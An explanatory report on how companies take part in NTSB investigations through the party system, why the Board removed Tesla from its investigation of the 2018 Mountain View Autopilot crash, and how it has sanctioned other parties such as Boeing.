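# The NTSB party system, Tesla's removal in 2018, and the investigation of AI incidents

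## How do companies take part in an NTSB investigation?

When a car or an aircraft crashes, the company that built it often knows more about it than anyone else and has the most to lose from the findings. Investigators need the company's engineers but have good reason to be wary of them. The same problem arises with AI, because the developer holds the model, logs and internal records that an outside investigator would want to see.

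The US National Transportation Safety Board (the NTSB, or the Board) has dealt with this difficulty for decades through what it calls the party system. Companies help with fact-finding, and their staff work under NTSB investigators, but they take no part in deciding what caused the accident.

### The Board, its caseload and its rules

The Board is an independent federal agency, separate from the Department of Transportation and from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the Board must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with significant events on railways, transit systems, roads, waterways and pipelines and in commercial space flight. It chooses which road crashes to investigate, and works on them with state or local authorities. It mainly produces findings of probable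 cause (its formal statements of why accidents happened) and safety recommendations. The Board's five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on both.

The Board cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must reply to a recommendation within 90 days, according to the NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017), the notice explaining the Board's current rules, but the reply can be a refusal. The Board also cannot regulate manufacturers or fine them over the safety of their products, and it does not decide who is legally liable.

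About 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents and 500 other accidents come to the NTSB each year, and it has about 400 employees, according to its web page *The Party System*, last updated in March 2025. That is roughly six cases a year per employee. Other recent staffing figures are slightly higher. The Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a House committee that it had 427 employees and almost 1,250 active investigations, as Ewing reported for the magazine *FLYING*, and the NTSB requested 450 positions in its *FY2027 Budget Submission* (2026). The NTSB sent investigators to 242 domestic cases in 2025, a year in which it adopted 1,436 reports, so most cases evidently get no team at the scene.

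On its web page, the NTSB presents the party system as a way of stretching its resources by borrowing outside experts. It puts more weight on the parties' knowledge in the guidance that accompanies its *Certification of Party Representative*, the form that company staff sign. It calls the system the most effective way to investigate major transport accidents, because parties know things about their own products and operations that NTSB staff may not. As a side benefit, it says, a company whose engineers take part learns early what it needs to know to start fixing the product.

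The binding rules are in Part 831 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the NTSB revised in 2017. The new text took effect on 31 July of that year, so it governed investigations in 2018. It has hardly changed since. Amendments up to 2022 only adjusted the size of a civil penalty, and the section on parties had the same wording in January 2025, according to FindLaw's copy. AVweb's *NTSB Lays Out Its Proposal For Investigating Commercial Space Crashes* describes a proposed new subpart on commercial space accidents, but the contents list in the eCFR's *Title 49* for 16 June 2026 does not show it. The copy of Part 831 attached to the party form dates from April 2010 and differs from the 2017 text on several points that matter to companies.

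### From designation to the Board meeting

When the Board investigates a crash, the investigator-in-charge, a senior career employee, runs the case. He or she holds an organisational meeting near the scene and names the parties there. According to the NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024), the usual candidates are the operator, the makers of the vehicle and its engine, the unions, whoever runs the road or the port, and the emergency services.

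To qualify as a party, an organisation must have been involved in the accident through its employees, functions, activities or products, and it must be able to supply qualified technical staff who will actively help. Meeting both conditions does not give it a right to be a party. Under the 2017 text, the NTSB recognises that right only for the FAA, and the older party guidance adds the Coast Guard in marine cases. No organisation therefore has a right to be a party in a road crash investigation, although the Board must find an appropriate role for other federal agencies.

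The NTSB also restricts whom a party may send. Representatives may not hold legal positions or represent claimants or insurers, and where practicable they must not have been directly involved in the accident. Under its guidance, the NTSB turns away executives who lack needed expertise, and it accepts outside consultants only in extremely rare circumstances, because parties are there to contribute their own knowledge. Victims' families cannot be parties either. During the 2017 revision, the National Air Disaster Alliance/Foundation asked the Board to admit family organisations, but the NTSB refused, saying they were not technical experts in the sense its investigations require.

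The company's representatives then sign the party agreement. The 2010 text covered this signature under aviation, but since 2017 the NTSB has required it in every mode of transport, except from federal agencies. Each representative acknowledges that the company may lose party status for conduct that harms the investigation or goes against the Board's instructions, and certifies that the purpose of taking part is to assist the safety investigation, not to prepare for litigation. Under the agreement, the facts may still come up in court later, and the company agrees not to claim privilege in a civil case over records it received by taking part.

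One of the signatories is the party coordinator, who speaks for the company inside the investigation. The NTSB wants a coordinator senior enough to answer requests with little need for approval. The other representatives join working groups, each led by an NTSB investigator called the group chairman. In a highway case, the groups typically cover subjects such as the vehicle, the road, the motor carrier and human performance. A party joins only the groups where its expertise is relevant, so a carmaker might help examine the vehicle and its recorders but not the road.

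Work at the scene typically lasts four to ten days, with a progress meeting most evenings. Journalists, lawyers and the companies' press staff may not attend these meetings, according to the NTSB. A group member who finds something must tell the group chairman at once, and may tell the company's own coordinator only after the chairman knows.

Under the NTSB guidance, the members of each group must compile and agree on field notes, with photographs and documents attached, before they leave. Every member reviews and signs the notes, and the investigator-in-charge must approve them. A member who disputes a passage still signs, and writes the objection into the notes. This is probably when a company has most influence on the factual record and when it commits itself most firmly to that record, because a manufacturer will find it hard to dispute a measurement later if its own engineer has signed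 for it.

The group chairman later turns the notes into a factual report and sends the members a draft for comment. The chairman is responsible for the report and does not need their agreement, but a party that still objects can raise the matter at a technical review meeting. The factual reports then go into the public docket, the published file of the investigation.

After that, the company can contribute only a party submission, a document in which it may propose findings, a probable cause and safety recommendations. The investigator-in-charge sets the deadline. In its guidance, the NTSB encourages these submissions and tells parties to send copies to one another. It also puts them in the public docket, so any reader can compare the manufacturer's proposals with the Board's findings.

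Board staff analyse the evidence and write the report without the parties. The five members then deliberate in a public meeting in Washington, where parties may watch but may not interact with the members. Airlines for America, an airline trade group, had asked the Board to show parties the draft final report, including its analysis, and fourteen commenters addressed the question during the 2017 revision of the regulation. The NTSB declined to write this into the regulation but said it would share drafts when it judged that doing so would benefit an investigation.

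### What a party owes the Board, and what it may say

A party must follow the directions of NTSB staff and must not withhold relevant information. If a manufacturer reviews its own processes because of the accident, it must also tell the investigator-in-charge what the review covers and hand over the findings. It must mark any legally privileged content, and the NTSB then decides whether that content is relevant. The NTSB originally proposed requiring companies to get approval for some of these reviews, but it dropped that requirement after Boeing, the aircraft maker Textron and the engine maker GE objected that waiting for approval could delay safety improvements.

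A company is most likely to get into trouble over its public statements. Section 831.13 covers information related to the accident, anything the Board collects or compiles, and any news of the investigation's progress. With a few exceptions, parties may not release information they obtain during the investigation until the NTSB has released it publicly. Parties are not free to comment on facts just because the Board has announced them at the scene.

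The NTSB declined to confirm in the 2017 text that a company is free to publish records it made before a crash. The Kettles Law Firm had asked for that confirmation and enclosed a 2008 letter from the Board's general counsel that supported the idea. The NTSB reasoned that training and maintenance records can be critical to finding a cause even though they predate the accident, so the definition had to stay flexible and parties should coordinate with the investigator-in-charge. For a carmaker that holds a vehicle's stored data, it is safest to ask the investigator-in-charge before publishing any of it.

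The NTSB gives two main reasons for wanting to be the only source of information. An early release may be wrong or incomplete, which leaves investigators to correct it, and it can weaken public confidence in the result. The NTSB adds that a company that hints at someone else's fault is likely to provoke a similar response.

Companies may still make some public statements during an investigation. The NTSB's 2024 media guidance offers, with a caution, the rule of thumb that a company may say after an accident whatever it could have said the day before. A manufacturer may describe its equipment in general terms, say how many units are in service and how many accidents they have had, and explain how it is cooperating. It may not characterise how the equipment performed in the accident, suggest that the crew acted wrongly, or insist that its product played no harmful part. The media guidance was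 issued six years after the Tesla case and quotes the pre-2017 wording of section 831.13, so it is better evidence of how the Board reads its rule than of the rule's exact terms. Under the party guidance, companies may not comment publicly on possible findings until the Board adopts its final report, which can take more than a year. The Board finished its investigation of the January 2024 door plug blowout on an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in June 2025.

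The NTSB's limits on sharing information during an investigation still allow a company to warn people about a defect. Inside the company, a party may share information with those who need it to address a safety issue, and the NTSB asks only that it report any planned improvement before carrying it out. The older party guidance was stricter, requiring the investigator-in-charge to approve any sharing beyond the staff who were taking part. Messages to customers still need approval, so the company must send the investigator-in-charge a written draft and obtain permission before release. Section 831.13 sets no time limit for the Board's answer, so the timing of a warning depends a good deal on how quickly that official responds.

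The main sanction for breaking these rules is revocation of party status. The NTSB may suspend or revoke it if a party ignores instructions, withholds information or otherwise disrupts or prejudices the investigation. Fines matter little, because the civil penalty in Part 831 was at most $1,850 in 2022 and applies only to a short list of provisions in the Board's statute. United Airlines wanted a hearing before a neutral third party, such as a federal judge, before any removal. The NTSB answered that a company is not entitled to a hearing because losing party status does not deprive it of a significant property interest. It called removal "a tool of last resort" that it had rarely needed, and it removed Tesla less than a year later.

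### Powers that do not depend on party status

The Board can credibly threaten to revoke a company's party status because it can get evidence without the company's cooperation. Its legal powers apply to everybody. An investigator may enter property where an accident happened or where wreckage lies, copy relevant records of any date, take possession of them if necessary, and question anyone who has relevant knowledge. The NTSB can also issue subpoenas for testimony and evidence, including personal electronic devices, and a federal court can enforce them.

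The Board alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence or extracts data from it. In highway cases, its staff may examine any vehicle or part of one, in cooperation with the owner or operator and in a way that preserves the evidence. Its investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies, with an exception for suspected crimes. A manufacturer cannot withhold a document by calling it a trade secret. It can mark the pages as confidential, and the Board must give it a chance to comment and at least ten days' notice before disclosure. The Board may still publish what it needs to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause.

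A company that loses party status still has to produce its records. It loses its place in the groups, its early sight of the facts, and apparently its right to file a party submission, since in 2017 the NTSB changed the wording on who may file from "any person" to parties only. The Board also loses some of the company's willing help. A subpoena can compel a document or an answer, but it is a poor way to get an engineer to point out that the investigators are asking the wrong question. The ban on releasing information in section 831.13 is directed at parties, so a company may be harder to keep quiet once it is outside the investigation.

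## Why was Tesla removed from the Mountain View investigation?

The NTSB revoked Tesla's party status because the company twice published its own account of a fatal crash while the Board was still investigating it. The Board warned Tesla after the first statement and removed it after the second, which blamed the dead driver.

### The crash and Autopilot

At 9:27 a.m. on 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving a 2017 Tesla Model X south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. He was in a carpool lane, just to the right of a lane that splits off towards another highway. A paved wedge called the gore area separates the two lanes, with a concrete barrier at its far end. The car moved left into the wedge and struck the end of the barrier at about 71 mph, according to the NTSB's web page on the case, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With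 Partial Driving Automation*. The crash involved two other vehicles, tore away the front of the Tesla, and set its battery on fire. Bystanders pulled Huang out before the flames reached him, but he died of his injuries in hospital.

A crash attenuator, which absorbs some of the force of an impact, normally protects the end of that barrier. A Toyota Prius had crushed the attenuator 11 days earlier, and the state had not repaired it.

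Autopilot is Tesla's name for a set of driver-assistance features. Huang was using two of them: a cruise control that holds a chosen speed and slows for the car ahead, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Engineers class this combination as Level 2, or partial automation. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over.

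Tesla told drivers to stay alert and keep their hands on the wheel. The car checked for hands by sensing the turning force, or torque, that the driver applied to the wheel. *Tesla Blames Driver in Latest Fatal Model X Crash* (Korosec, 2018) explained that if the car sensed no torque for a while, it gave visual and then audible alerts, and that after several warnings it was supposed to switch Autopilot off. Torque is a crude measure of attention, since a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone.

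### Three statements in two weeks

The NTSB sent two investigators on 27 March and said on Twitter that it did not yet know whether the automated controls had been on. Tesla published its first post the same day. It had not yet been able to recover the car's logs, so the post discussed the road. Tesla attributed the severity of the crash to the missing attenuator and said Tesla owners had driven that stretch with Autopilot engaged about 85,000 times since 2015 without any accident it knew of, as Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reported. *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency* (Korosec, 2018) reports that Tesla also said it did not plan to share more details until the investigation was over, out of respect for the family's privacy.

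Three days later, late on a Friday night, Tesla, which now had the logs, announced that Autopilot had been on, with the following distance set to the minimum. It wrote that the car had given Huang several visual alerts and one audible alert earlier in the trip to put his hands on the wheel, and had not detected them there in the last six seconds before the crash. It added that he had had a clear view of the divider for about five seconds and 150 metres but had taken no action. Most of the rest of the post, which Tesla Motors Club (2018) reprinted in full, defended Autopilot's safety record.

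On 1 April an NTSB spokesman told reporters that the agency was "unhappy with the release of investigative information by Tesla", according to Fortune's timeline of the dispute, *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018). The next day Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that he had a lot of respect for the NTSB, but that it was only an advisory body and Tesla would always immediately release critical crash data affecting public safety.

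Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, spoke to Musk by phone on 6 April. The fullest account of the call is in the letter Sumwalt sent Musk six days later (NTSB, 2018). Sumwalt explained the party system and noted that Tesla's representative had signed the party agreement. He raised Tesla's earlier release of crash data, which he regarded as a breach, and warned that the Board typically revokes the status of parties that break the rules. Musk replied that Tesla would like to remain a party. Sumwalt took this to imply that Tesla would follow the rules, though he did not record an explicit promise. A spokesman said Sumwalt afterwards described the conversation as "very constructive".

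Around 10 April, after Huang's family had hired a law firm, Tesla emailed journalists a third statement. It said that, according to the family, Huang knew Autopilot was not perfect and had told them it was unreliable in that exact location, yet he used it there anyway. Tesla argued that because the day was clear, the crash could only have happened if he was not paying attention, "despite the car providing multiple warnings to do so". The company denied any moral or legal liability and said the "false impression that Autopilot is unsafe" would cause harm on the roads. The family's lawyers replied that Autopilot was defective and had probably caused Huang's death.

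The NTSB learned of this statement on 11 April. That evening Sumwalt and the agency's managing director, Dennis Jones, told Musk by phone that the Board had revoked Tesla's party status. The call seems to have ended abruptly. At a hearing the following year on a fatal crash involving an Uber test car, Sumwalt said of Uber's chief executive that "he did not hang up on me", according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* (2020).

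### The Board's reasons

In his letter of 12 April, Sumwalt objected that Tesla had issued the latest statement without telling or consulting the NTSB. He called the information in it incomplete, "analytical in nature" and speculative about the cause of the crash, but did not accuse Tesla of publishing anything false. He wrote that only the appropriate NTSB staff may disclose investigative findings before the Board adopts its final report, and that they release only verified facts.

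The Board's public announcement that day gave a slightly different reason, that Tesla had released "investigative information before it was vetted and confirmed", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla and NTSB tried and failed to hash the issue out*. This fits the post of 30 March better than the statement of 10 April, which contained little new data. Tesla had received only a warning for publishing data. Four days after that warning, it published a conclusion about the cause and lost its party status. The Board may have minded the conclusion more, or it might have removed Tesla for any second breach, and Sumwalt's letter supports both readings.

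The Board limited the penalty to this one case. Tesla remained a party to the investigations of a Model S crash near Culver City, California, in January 2018, and of a battery fire after a Model X hit a house in Lake Forest, California, in August 2017.

### Tesla's account of its departure

On the night of 11 April, Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw from the party agreement because the agreement barred it from releasing information about Autopilot, a restriction it considered bad for public safety. It called a ban lasting more than a year "unacceptable" and promised to keep giving the NTSB technical help.

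On 12 April, Tesla said the NTSB was "more concerned with press headlines than actually promoting safety". It said the agency had repeatedly given the media partial information, in violation of its own rules, while trying to stop Tesla from telling all the facts. Tesla said it would complain officially to Congress and file a freedom of information request to learn why the agency was focusing on "the safest cars in America" and ignoring the least safe.

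This second statement dated the withdrawal to Tuesday, 10 April. If Tesla had left before blaming Huang, it could argue that the agreement no longer bound it by then. But Tesla's first announcement put the withdrawal on Wednesday, after the statement about Huang had gone out. Sumwalt's letter doesn't mention an earlier withdrawal, and he would hardly have needed to revoke a status that Tesla had already given up. Korosec (2018) says in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* that Tesla withdrew to pre-empt its removal. Tesla may well have wanted to leave, but the evidence is much stronger that the Board removed it.

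Tesla was partly right about the delay. The Board took 23 months to reach its conclusions, and a party may not discuss possible causes in public until then. But the NTSB published the main log data much sooner, in a preliminary report in June 2018, about ten weeks after Tesla's second post. The agreement also did not stop Tesla from citing Autopilot's general safety record.

The public safety argument is weaker. Sumwalt said that nothing in the agreement stops a company from taking "swift and effective measures to counter a threat to public safety", and the release rules let a party warn its customers if the investigator-in-charge approves. But Tesla was telling owners that Autopilot was safe, not warning them of a danger. Huang's complaint about that stretch of road was the one detail that might have helped other drivers, and Tesla used it as evidence against him.

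Tesla accused the NTSB of releasing partial information but gave no examples in its statement. The rule that only the NTSB may publish facts during an investigation treats the agency and the parties unequally, but Tesla's representative had agreed to it.

Tesla's complaint that the Board focused on it has some merit. Between May 2016 and March 2019, the Board investigated four crashes of partially automated cars, and all four were Teslas. But it also investigated a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas and the Uber test car that killed someone in Tempe, Arizona, so it presumably chose cases for what it could learn from them about automation. Tesla was also correct that the regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), not the NTSB. This doesn't affect whether Tesla broke the agreement, but it helps explain why a carmaker might be willing to lose party status.

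### What the Board found without Tesla as a party

The Board met on 25 February 2020 to determine the probable cause. It found that Autopilot had steered the car into the gore area "due to system limitations", and that Huang had not responded because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too heavily on Autopilot. Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement contributed to the crash by making it easier for him to become complacent. The Board attributed the severity of his injuries partly to the damaged attenuator, which the California Highway Patrol had failed to report and the state transport department had been slow to repair.

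The NTSB published its reconstruction of the last ten seconds before the crash in a news release, which the trade magazine ISHN reprinted. The speed limit was 65 mph, and Huang had set the cruise control to 75. At first the car was following a vehicle about 83 feet ahead, which kept its speed to about 65 mph. Then, 5.9 seconds and about 560 feet before the impact, Autosteer began steering left towards the gore area. With 3.9 seconds left, the cruise control no longer detected a vehicle in front, so the car began to accelerate from 62 mph towards its set speed. The forward collision warning did not sound, the automatic emergency brakes did not engage, and Huang neither braked nor steered.

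The steering error occurred because the software that processed the car's camera images had limits and failed to keep the car accurately in its lane. Tesla had not designed the collision-avoidance systems to detect a crash attenuator. The evidence about the phone is more circumstantial. A strategy game was open on Huang's iPhone during the drive, and the Board inferred from this and his lack of reaction that he was probably distracted.

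Autopilot had also steered Huang's car towards the same area days earlier, and he had corrected it in time. ABC7 News reported that documents the NTSB released in February 2020 supported his family's account of earlier trips.

The Board still depended on Tesla's data for much of this. Its account of the final seconds came from what Tesla calls "Carlog" data, stored on a memory card in the car. Standard crash recorders would not have been enough. The NTSB (2021) said in comments to NHTSA that, in recent crashes of automated vehicles, these recorders had not captured whether the automation was on or what it had detected, so investigators worked with manufacturers and operators to interpret proprietary data, for which no independent tools were on sale.

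Tesla's removal is weak evidence that the Board can get what it needs from a company it has expelled. Tesla already had the logs by 30 March, almost two weeks before its removal, and it had promised to keep helping. The case would be a better test if Tesla had withheld the logs before losing its status.

### Tesla's claims beside the findings

Most of the facts that Tesla published were accurate. The trouble lay in what it left out and in the conclusion it drew.

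| Tesla's claim | What the NTSB found | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot was on | It had been on continuously for almost 19 minutes | True |
| The crushed attenuator made the crash so severe | The damaged attenuator contributed to the severity of Huang's injuries | True |
| The car gave several visual warnings and an audible one | In that last stretch it gave two visual and one audible, all more than 15 minutes before the crash | True, but left out the timing |
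| The car detected no hands on the wheel for six seconds | Correct, but it had detected them for 34 of the last 60 seconds | True, but selective |
| Huang took no action, despite a clear view for about five seconds | He took none, but Autopilot had steered towards the barrier and then sped up | Left out the car's own part |
| Owners had made 85,000 Autopilot trips there without a known accident | Autopilot had steered Huang's car towards the same area before, and he had corrected it | Left out near misses |
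| The crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention | Distraction was one cause, and Autopilot's steering was another | Wrong as a full explanation |

The most important omission from Tesla's post of 30 March was that the car had steered towards the obstacle and accelerated. Anyone reading the post would have pictured a man who failed to avoid an obstacle. The NTSB's *HWY18FH011 Preliminary* (2018) included both facts, taken from the car's recorded data, and Tesla could presumably have found them in the logs it was quoting. It is harder to fault the company for citing the 85,000 trips, because it published that figure before it had the logs. Even so, a count of trips without accidents includes every trip on which the driver had to correct the car.

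Tesla used its claim about attention to clear Autopilot of blame, but the Board's findings rule that out. The claim is defensible if read very narrowly, because an alert driver would probably have steered back into the lane, as Huang had done before. The car gave no warning about the barrier, so the "multiple warnings" Tesla mentioned in the same sentence as that claim were about other things.

Tesla's general safety statistics did not support its case either. The company cited one death per 320 million miles in Teslas with Autopilot hardware, against one per 86 million for all vehicles in the United States. The first figure includes miles driven with Autopilot off, and the comparison is between fairly new, expensive cars and all vehicles on the road. Tesla also cited an NHTSA finding that Autopilot had cut crash rates by 40%, which some safety experts called a misleading reading of the agency's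 data.

### The recommendations that Tesla left unanswered

The Board addressed none of its nine new recommendations to Tesla. Instead it repeated two that it had issued in 2017 to Tesla and five other carmakers, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida. It had asked them to stop drivers from using the automation in conditions it was not designed for, and to find a better way to detect whether drivers were paying attention. Without such safeguards, the Board found in 2020, "the risk for future crashes will remain" (*Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says*, The Christian Science Monitor).

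By September 2019 the Board had rated the other carmakers' responses acceptable but had received none from Tesla, according to Fortune (2019). In February 2020 it downgraded Tesla's status on both recommendations, which had been awaiting a response, to "Unacceptable Response". It also asked NHTSA to examine whether Autopilot posed an unreasonable risk and, if so, to make Tesla fix it, because the Board could not force Tesla to act.

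Tesla did at some point tell the NTSB, in response to the first recommendation, that limits on operating conditions do not apply to systems like Autopilot because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The Board disagreed, and blamed the lack of such limits, together with NHTSA's inaction, for another death in March 2019, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck in Delray Beach, Florida, much as in the Williston crash.

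Losing party status probably did not cause this standoff, because Tesla had already gone months without answering when the Board removed it. The end of the investigation did not change much either. In October 2021 Jennifer Homendy, by then the NTSB's chair, wrote to Musk that Tesla had still not responded after four years, according to PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021). InsideEVs reported that Tesla was the only one of the carmakers that had not responded.

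## Does the party system keep an investigation independent of the companies in it?

The NTSB keeps companies out of the analysis and the vote, which makes its conclusions fairly independent of them. The fact-gathering is less independent, because companies help with it and may later have to defend themselves in court over the accident.

### The conflict of interest

Parties help the NTSB only with the facts of a crash, so Salon (1999) overstated their role when it complained that the companies with the most to lose financially were helping to determine the cause. But a party's engineer can influence what a working group measures, which records it asks for and which explanations it pursues. Each group has one NTSB chairman and may have members from several companies, so the Board's staff can easily be outnumbered.

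A company also learns early which part or procedure interests the investigators, which helps if it expects a lawsuit. Victims' lawyers get the factual material later, through freedom of information requests, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal, and they may argue in court for a different cause from the Board's. Federal law keeps the Board's final report out of civil trials for damages, but according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a 2010 runway overrun, a factual report may be admissible. Companies therefore help establish the part of the record that a jury is most likely to see.

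A company probably damages an investigation more by not disclosing information than by arguing openly. An engineer's objection to a measurement goes into the field notes, but nobody else can examine a document that the company never mentioned. Kahl (2001), in *The Book Shelf*, a review for the victims' group National Air Disaster Alliance/Foundation, warned that relevant information is not always forthcoming and that investigators must know the right question to ask.

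In November 2011 the NTSB's chairman, Deborah Hersman, publicly criticised Pinnacle Airlines for failing to provide documents about the training and qualifications of two pilots, according to ISHN's *NTSB slams airline for withholding documents after fatal crash* (2011). Their plane had crashed near Buffalo, New York, almost three years earlier, killing 50 people.

According to Salon, defenders of the system reply that the parties' rival interests balance out. An airline would prefer to blame the aircraft, the aircraft's manufacturer would prefer to blame the crew, and the pilots' union has reasons to challenge both. This argument is good for airline crashes, where several organisations understand the same machine, but much weaker for a partially automated car, because the carmaker may be the only participant that understands the software.

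### RAND's study and what followed

By the late 1990s the Board faced conflicting pressures, its chairman told a meeting of aviation lawyers (Hall, 1998, *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*). Some parties wanted more influence, and a federal aviation commission had backed their proposal to let parties contribute to the analysis because it expected this to raise everyone's confidence. But victims' families and their lawyers thought the parties already had a great privilege, and worried that they could affect the direction or timing of an investigation.

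Hall opposed opening the analysis. He said it would raise the confidence of the parties admitted to it, while those left out would probably trust the Board less. But he defended the parties' role in fact-finding. He doubted that the Board, with about 400 employees, could finish its investigations in reasonable time without them unless it received far more money.

He had asked RAND, a non-profit research institution, to review the system. The study cost $400,000, according to Aviation Week's *Safety Board 'Pushed to Breaking Point'*. RAND used both quantitative and qualitative methods and called the study the most comprehensive examination in the agency's 30-year history.

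RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the party system works well in most circumstances, but that its inherent conflicts of interest could damage the integrity of an investigation, or appear to. It also found that poor training, equipment and facilities, and weak control of information, threatened the NTSB's ability to lead investigations. These problems make the conflicts of interest worse, because an agency short of experts depends more on the companies and is less able to notice when their answers are incomplete. According to FlightGlobal, RAND also called the NTSB "insular" for not using the expertise of universities and other agencies.

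RAND wanted to keep the party system but reform it. Lebow and colleagues proposed strengthening the party process, widening the Board's statements of cause, and improving its staffing, training and laboratories. According to Kahl, they also suggested letting outsiders, such as claimants or their lawyers, ask the Board to reconsider a case if a lawsuit turned up new evidence. That would have given the Board a way to learn of evidence a party had withheld.

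Hall blamed the shortage of investigators on the White House budget office, which he said had ignored repeated requests for more. The shortage has continued since he left. The Board had 416 employees in September 2025, down from 445 in the previous fiscal year, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). That is about as many as in 1998, and they handle more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year.

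In 2007, the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* still listed the Board's heavy reliance on experts with a stake in the outcome as an issue Congress might examine. It also raised a concern that companies were lobbying NTSB officials over the scope and wording of findings. Some experts wanted the Board to draw more on government laboratories and universities, much as RAND had suggested in 2000.

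The NTSB had received only five comments when it reviewed its investigation rules in 2014. An airline group, an engine maker and several labour organisations generally supported the party system, but all had members who had served as parties, so their support gives outsiders little reassurance. In the 2017 revision, the Board refused to admit victims' groups and allowed only parties to make submissions, which conflicts with the spirit of RAND's proposal for outsiders. But it has kept parties out of the analysis, as Hall wanted.

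### How the Board has punished other parties

Apart from Tesla, the Board has publicly sanctioned at least five parties since 2009, in four investigations.

| Party and case | Conduct | Sanction | What the party kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controllers' union, Hudson River collision, 2009 | Disputed the Board's account at two press conferences | Removal | No formal role, but the Board corrected its account |
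| American Airlines, Jackson Hole overrun, 2010 | Downloaded flight recorder data before delivering the recorder | Removal | No role, but no further penalty |
| UPS and its pilots' union, Birmingham crash, 2013 | Argued publicly over the crash and pilots' rest rules | Removal of both | No role, but little of the investigation remained |
| Tesla, Mountain View crash, 2018 | Published crash data, then blamed the driver | Removal | Party status in two other investigations |
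| Boeing, door plug blowout, 2024 | Gave journalists unreleased information and views on the cause | Loss of access to investigative information and of questions at the hearing | Party status and all its duties |

The Hudson River case is the most awkward for the Board. In August 2009, a small plane and a sightseeing helicopter collided near New York, killing nine people. Six days later, the Board announced that a controller had failed to warn the plane's pilot about several aircraft in his path, including the helicopter. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association held a press conference that day, and the Board then reminded it of its obligations (Wood, 2009, *NTSB removes ATC union from Hudson River mid-air investigation*). CBS News reported that the union held a second press conference the following Monday and said the Board had made a mistake. The Board removed the union from the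 investigation that evening.

The union was right that the controller could not at first see the helicopter, and the Board revised its account after the union's public pressure, according to NBC Philadelphia's *Air Traffic Controller Vindicated in Hudson Midair Collision*. AVweb's *NTSB Clarifies Role Of Teterboro Controller* reports that the Board objected to the union raising the error in public. Perhaps a private complaint would have worked just as fast. But the case shows the risk of letting only one body speak, which is that it can be wrong about how a named person did their job while everyone who knows better has promised to keep quiet.

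American Airlines lost its party status over its handling of evidence. One of its Boeing 757s ran off a runway in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in December 2010. The airline was supposed to send the flight recorders straight to Washington without reading them, according to AIN's *NTSB Strips American Airlines of Party Status in Overrun Investigation* (2011), but it flew the data recorder to Tulsa, Oklahoma, and downloaded it there. Hersman said two days after the overrun that nothing was missing or altered, but the Board removed the airline because the download "could have destroyed evidence critical to the investigation" (NTSB's *Runway Overrun, American Airlines Flight 2253* (2012)). The airline called the download part of its normal safety investigation and promised to review its procedures. The Board took no further action, according to FlightGlobal.

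The UPS case began with a dispute about fatigue. Around the first anniversary of a cargo plane crash in Birmingham, Alabama, that killed both pilots, their union, the Independent Pilots Association, mentioned the crash in a press release opposing the exemption of cargo crews from new rest rules. UPS replied in the comments section of a trade magazine's website that the facts of the flight did not support changing the rules, as Air Cargo Next reported. The Board found that the union and UPS had each published their own analysis before its public meeting, and removed both from the investigation, according to the release in ATC Network's *NTSB Revokes Party Status of a Union and an Airline*.

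The Board held that meeting on 9 September 2014, about two weeks later (NTSB's *Crash During a Nighttime Nonprecision Instrument Approach to Landing* (2014)). The fact-finding was already over, so the removals did little harm to either party except to its reputation. According to ISHN, the Board said its accident report would record the removals.

### Why Boeing stayed

On 25 June 2024 Elizabeth Lund, a Boeing senior vice president, briefed journalists about quality improvements and discussed the door plug that had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 that January. Two days later the NTSB (2024) objected in a letter to Boeing's chief executive that she had released unpublished information and speculated about causes. Some of what she said was inaccurate or new to the investigators. A week before, Boeing's chief engineer had also said that an incident on a Southwest Airlines 737, which the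 Board was still investigating, had nothing to do with design or manufacturing.

The Board had already warned Boeing in March. It wrote that it had considered removing Boeing as a party, but had decided to let it stay without access to the information investigators were producing. The Board would subpoena Boeing's witnesses for a hearing in August, where Boeing, unlike the parties to the hearing, could not question anyone. The Board also reported the breach to the Justice Department, which was investigating Boeing over an agreement that had let it avoid prosecution after the earlier 737 MAX crashes, according to the NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024).

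The Board did not explain why it stopped short of removing Boeing. It may have wanted to keep the expertise of Boeing's employees, as ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation* suggested. It probably also wanted to keep Boeing subject to the rules on publicity, which parties have to obey, and it reminded Boeing in its letter that they still applied. The restrictions took away most of the benefits of party status but kept the duties, which served the Board better than removing Tesla had.

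Boeing's attitude may have helped it keep its party status. It gave the Board a transcript of the briefing on request and said it deeply regretted some of its comments, according to Swezey's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information*. Tesla had said it would keep publishing. But both companies broke the rules again after a warning, and only Tesla lost its status, so it is hard to rule out that the Board goes easier on a company it needs more.

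### Does the threat of removal work?

A company loses less by being removed from an investigation if it already has the data. An airline must hand over its flight recorders unread, so it needs the investigation to learn what is on them. Tesla had its car's logs before the Board removed it, and could analyse them without anyone's permission.

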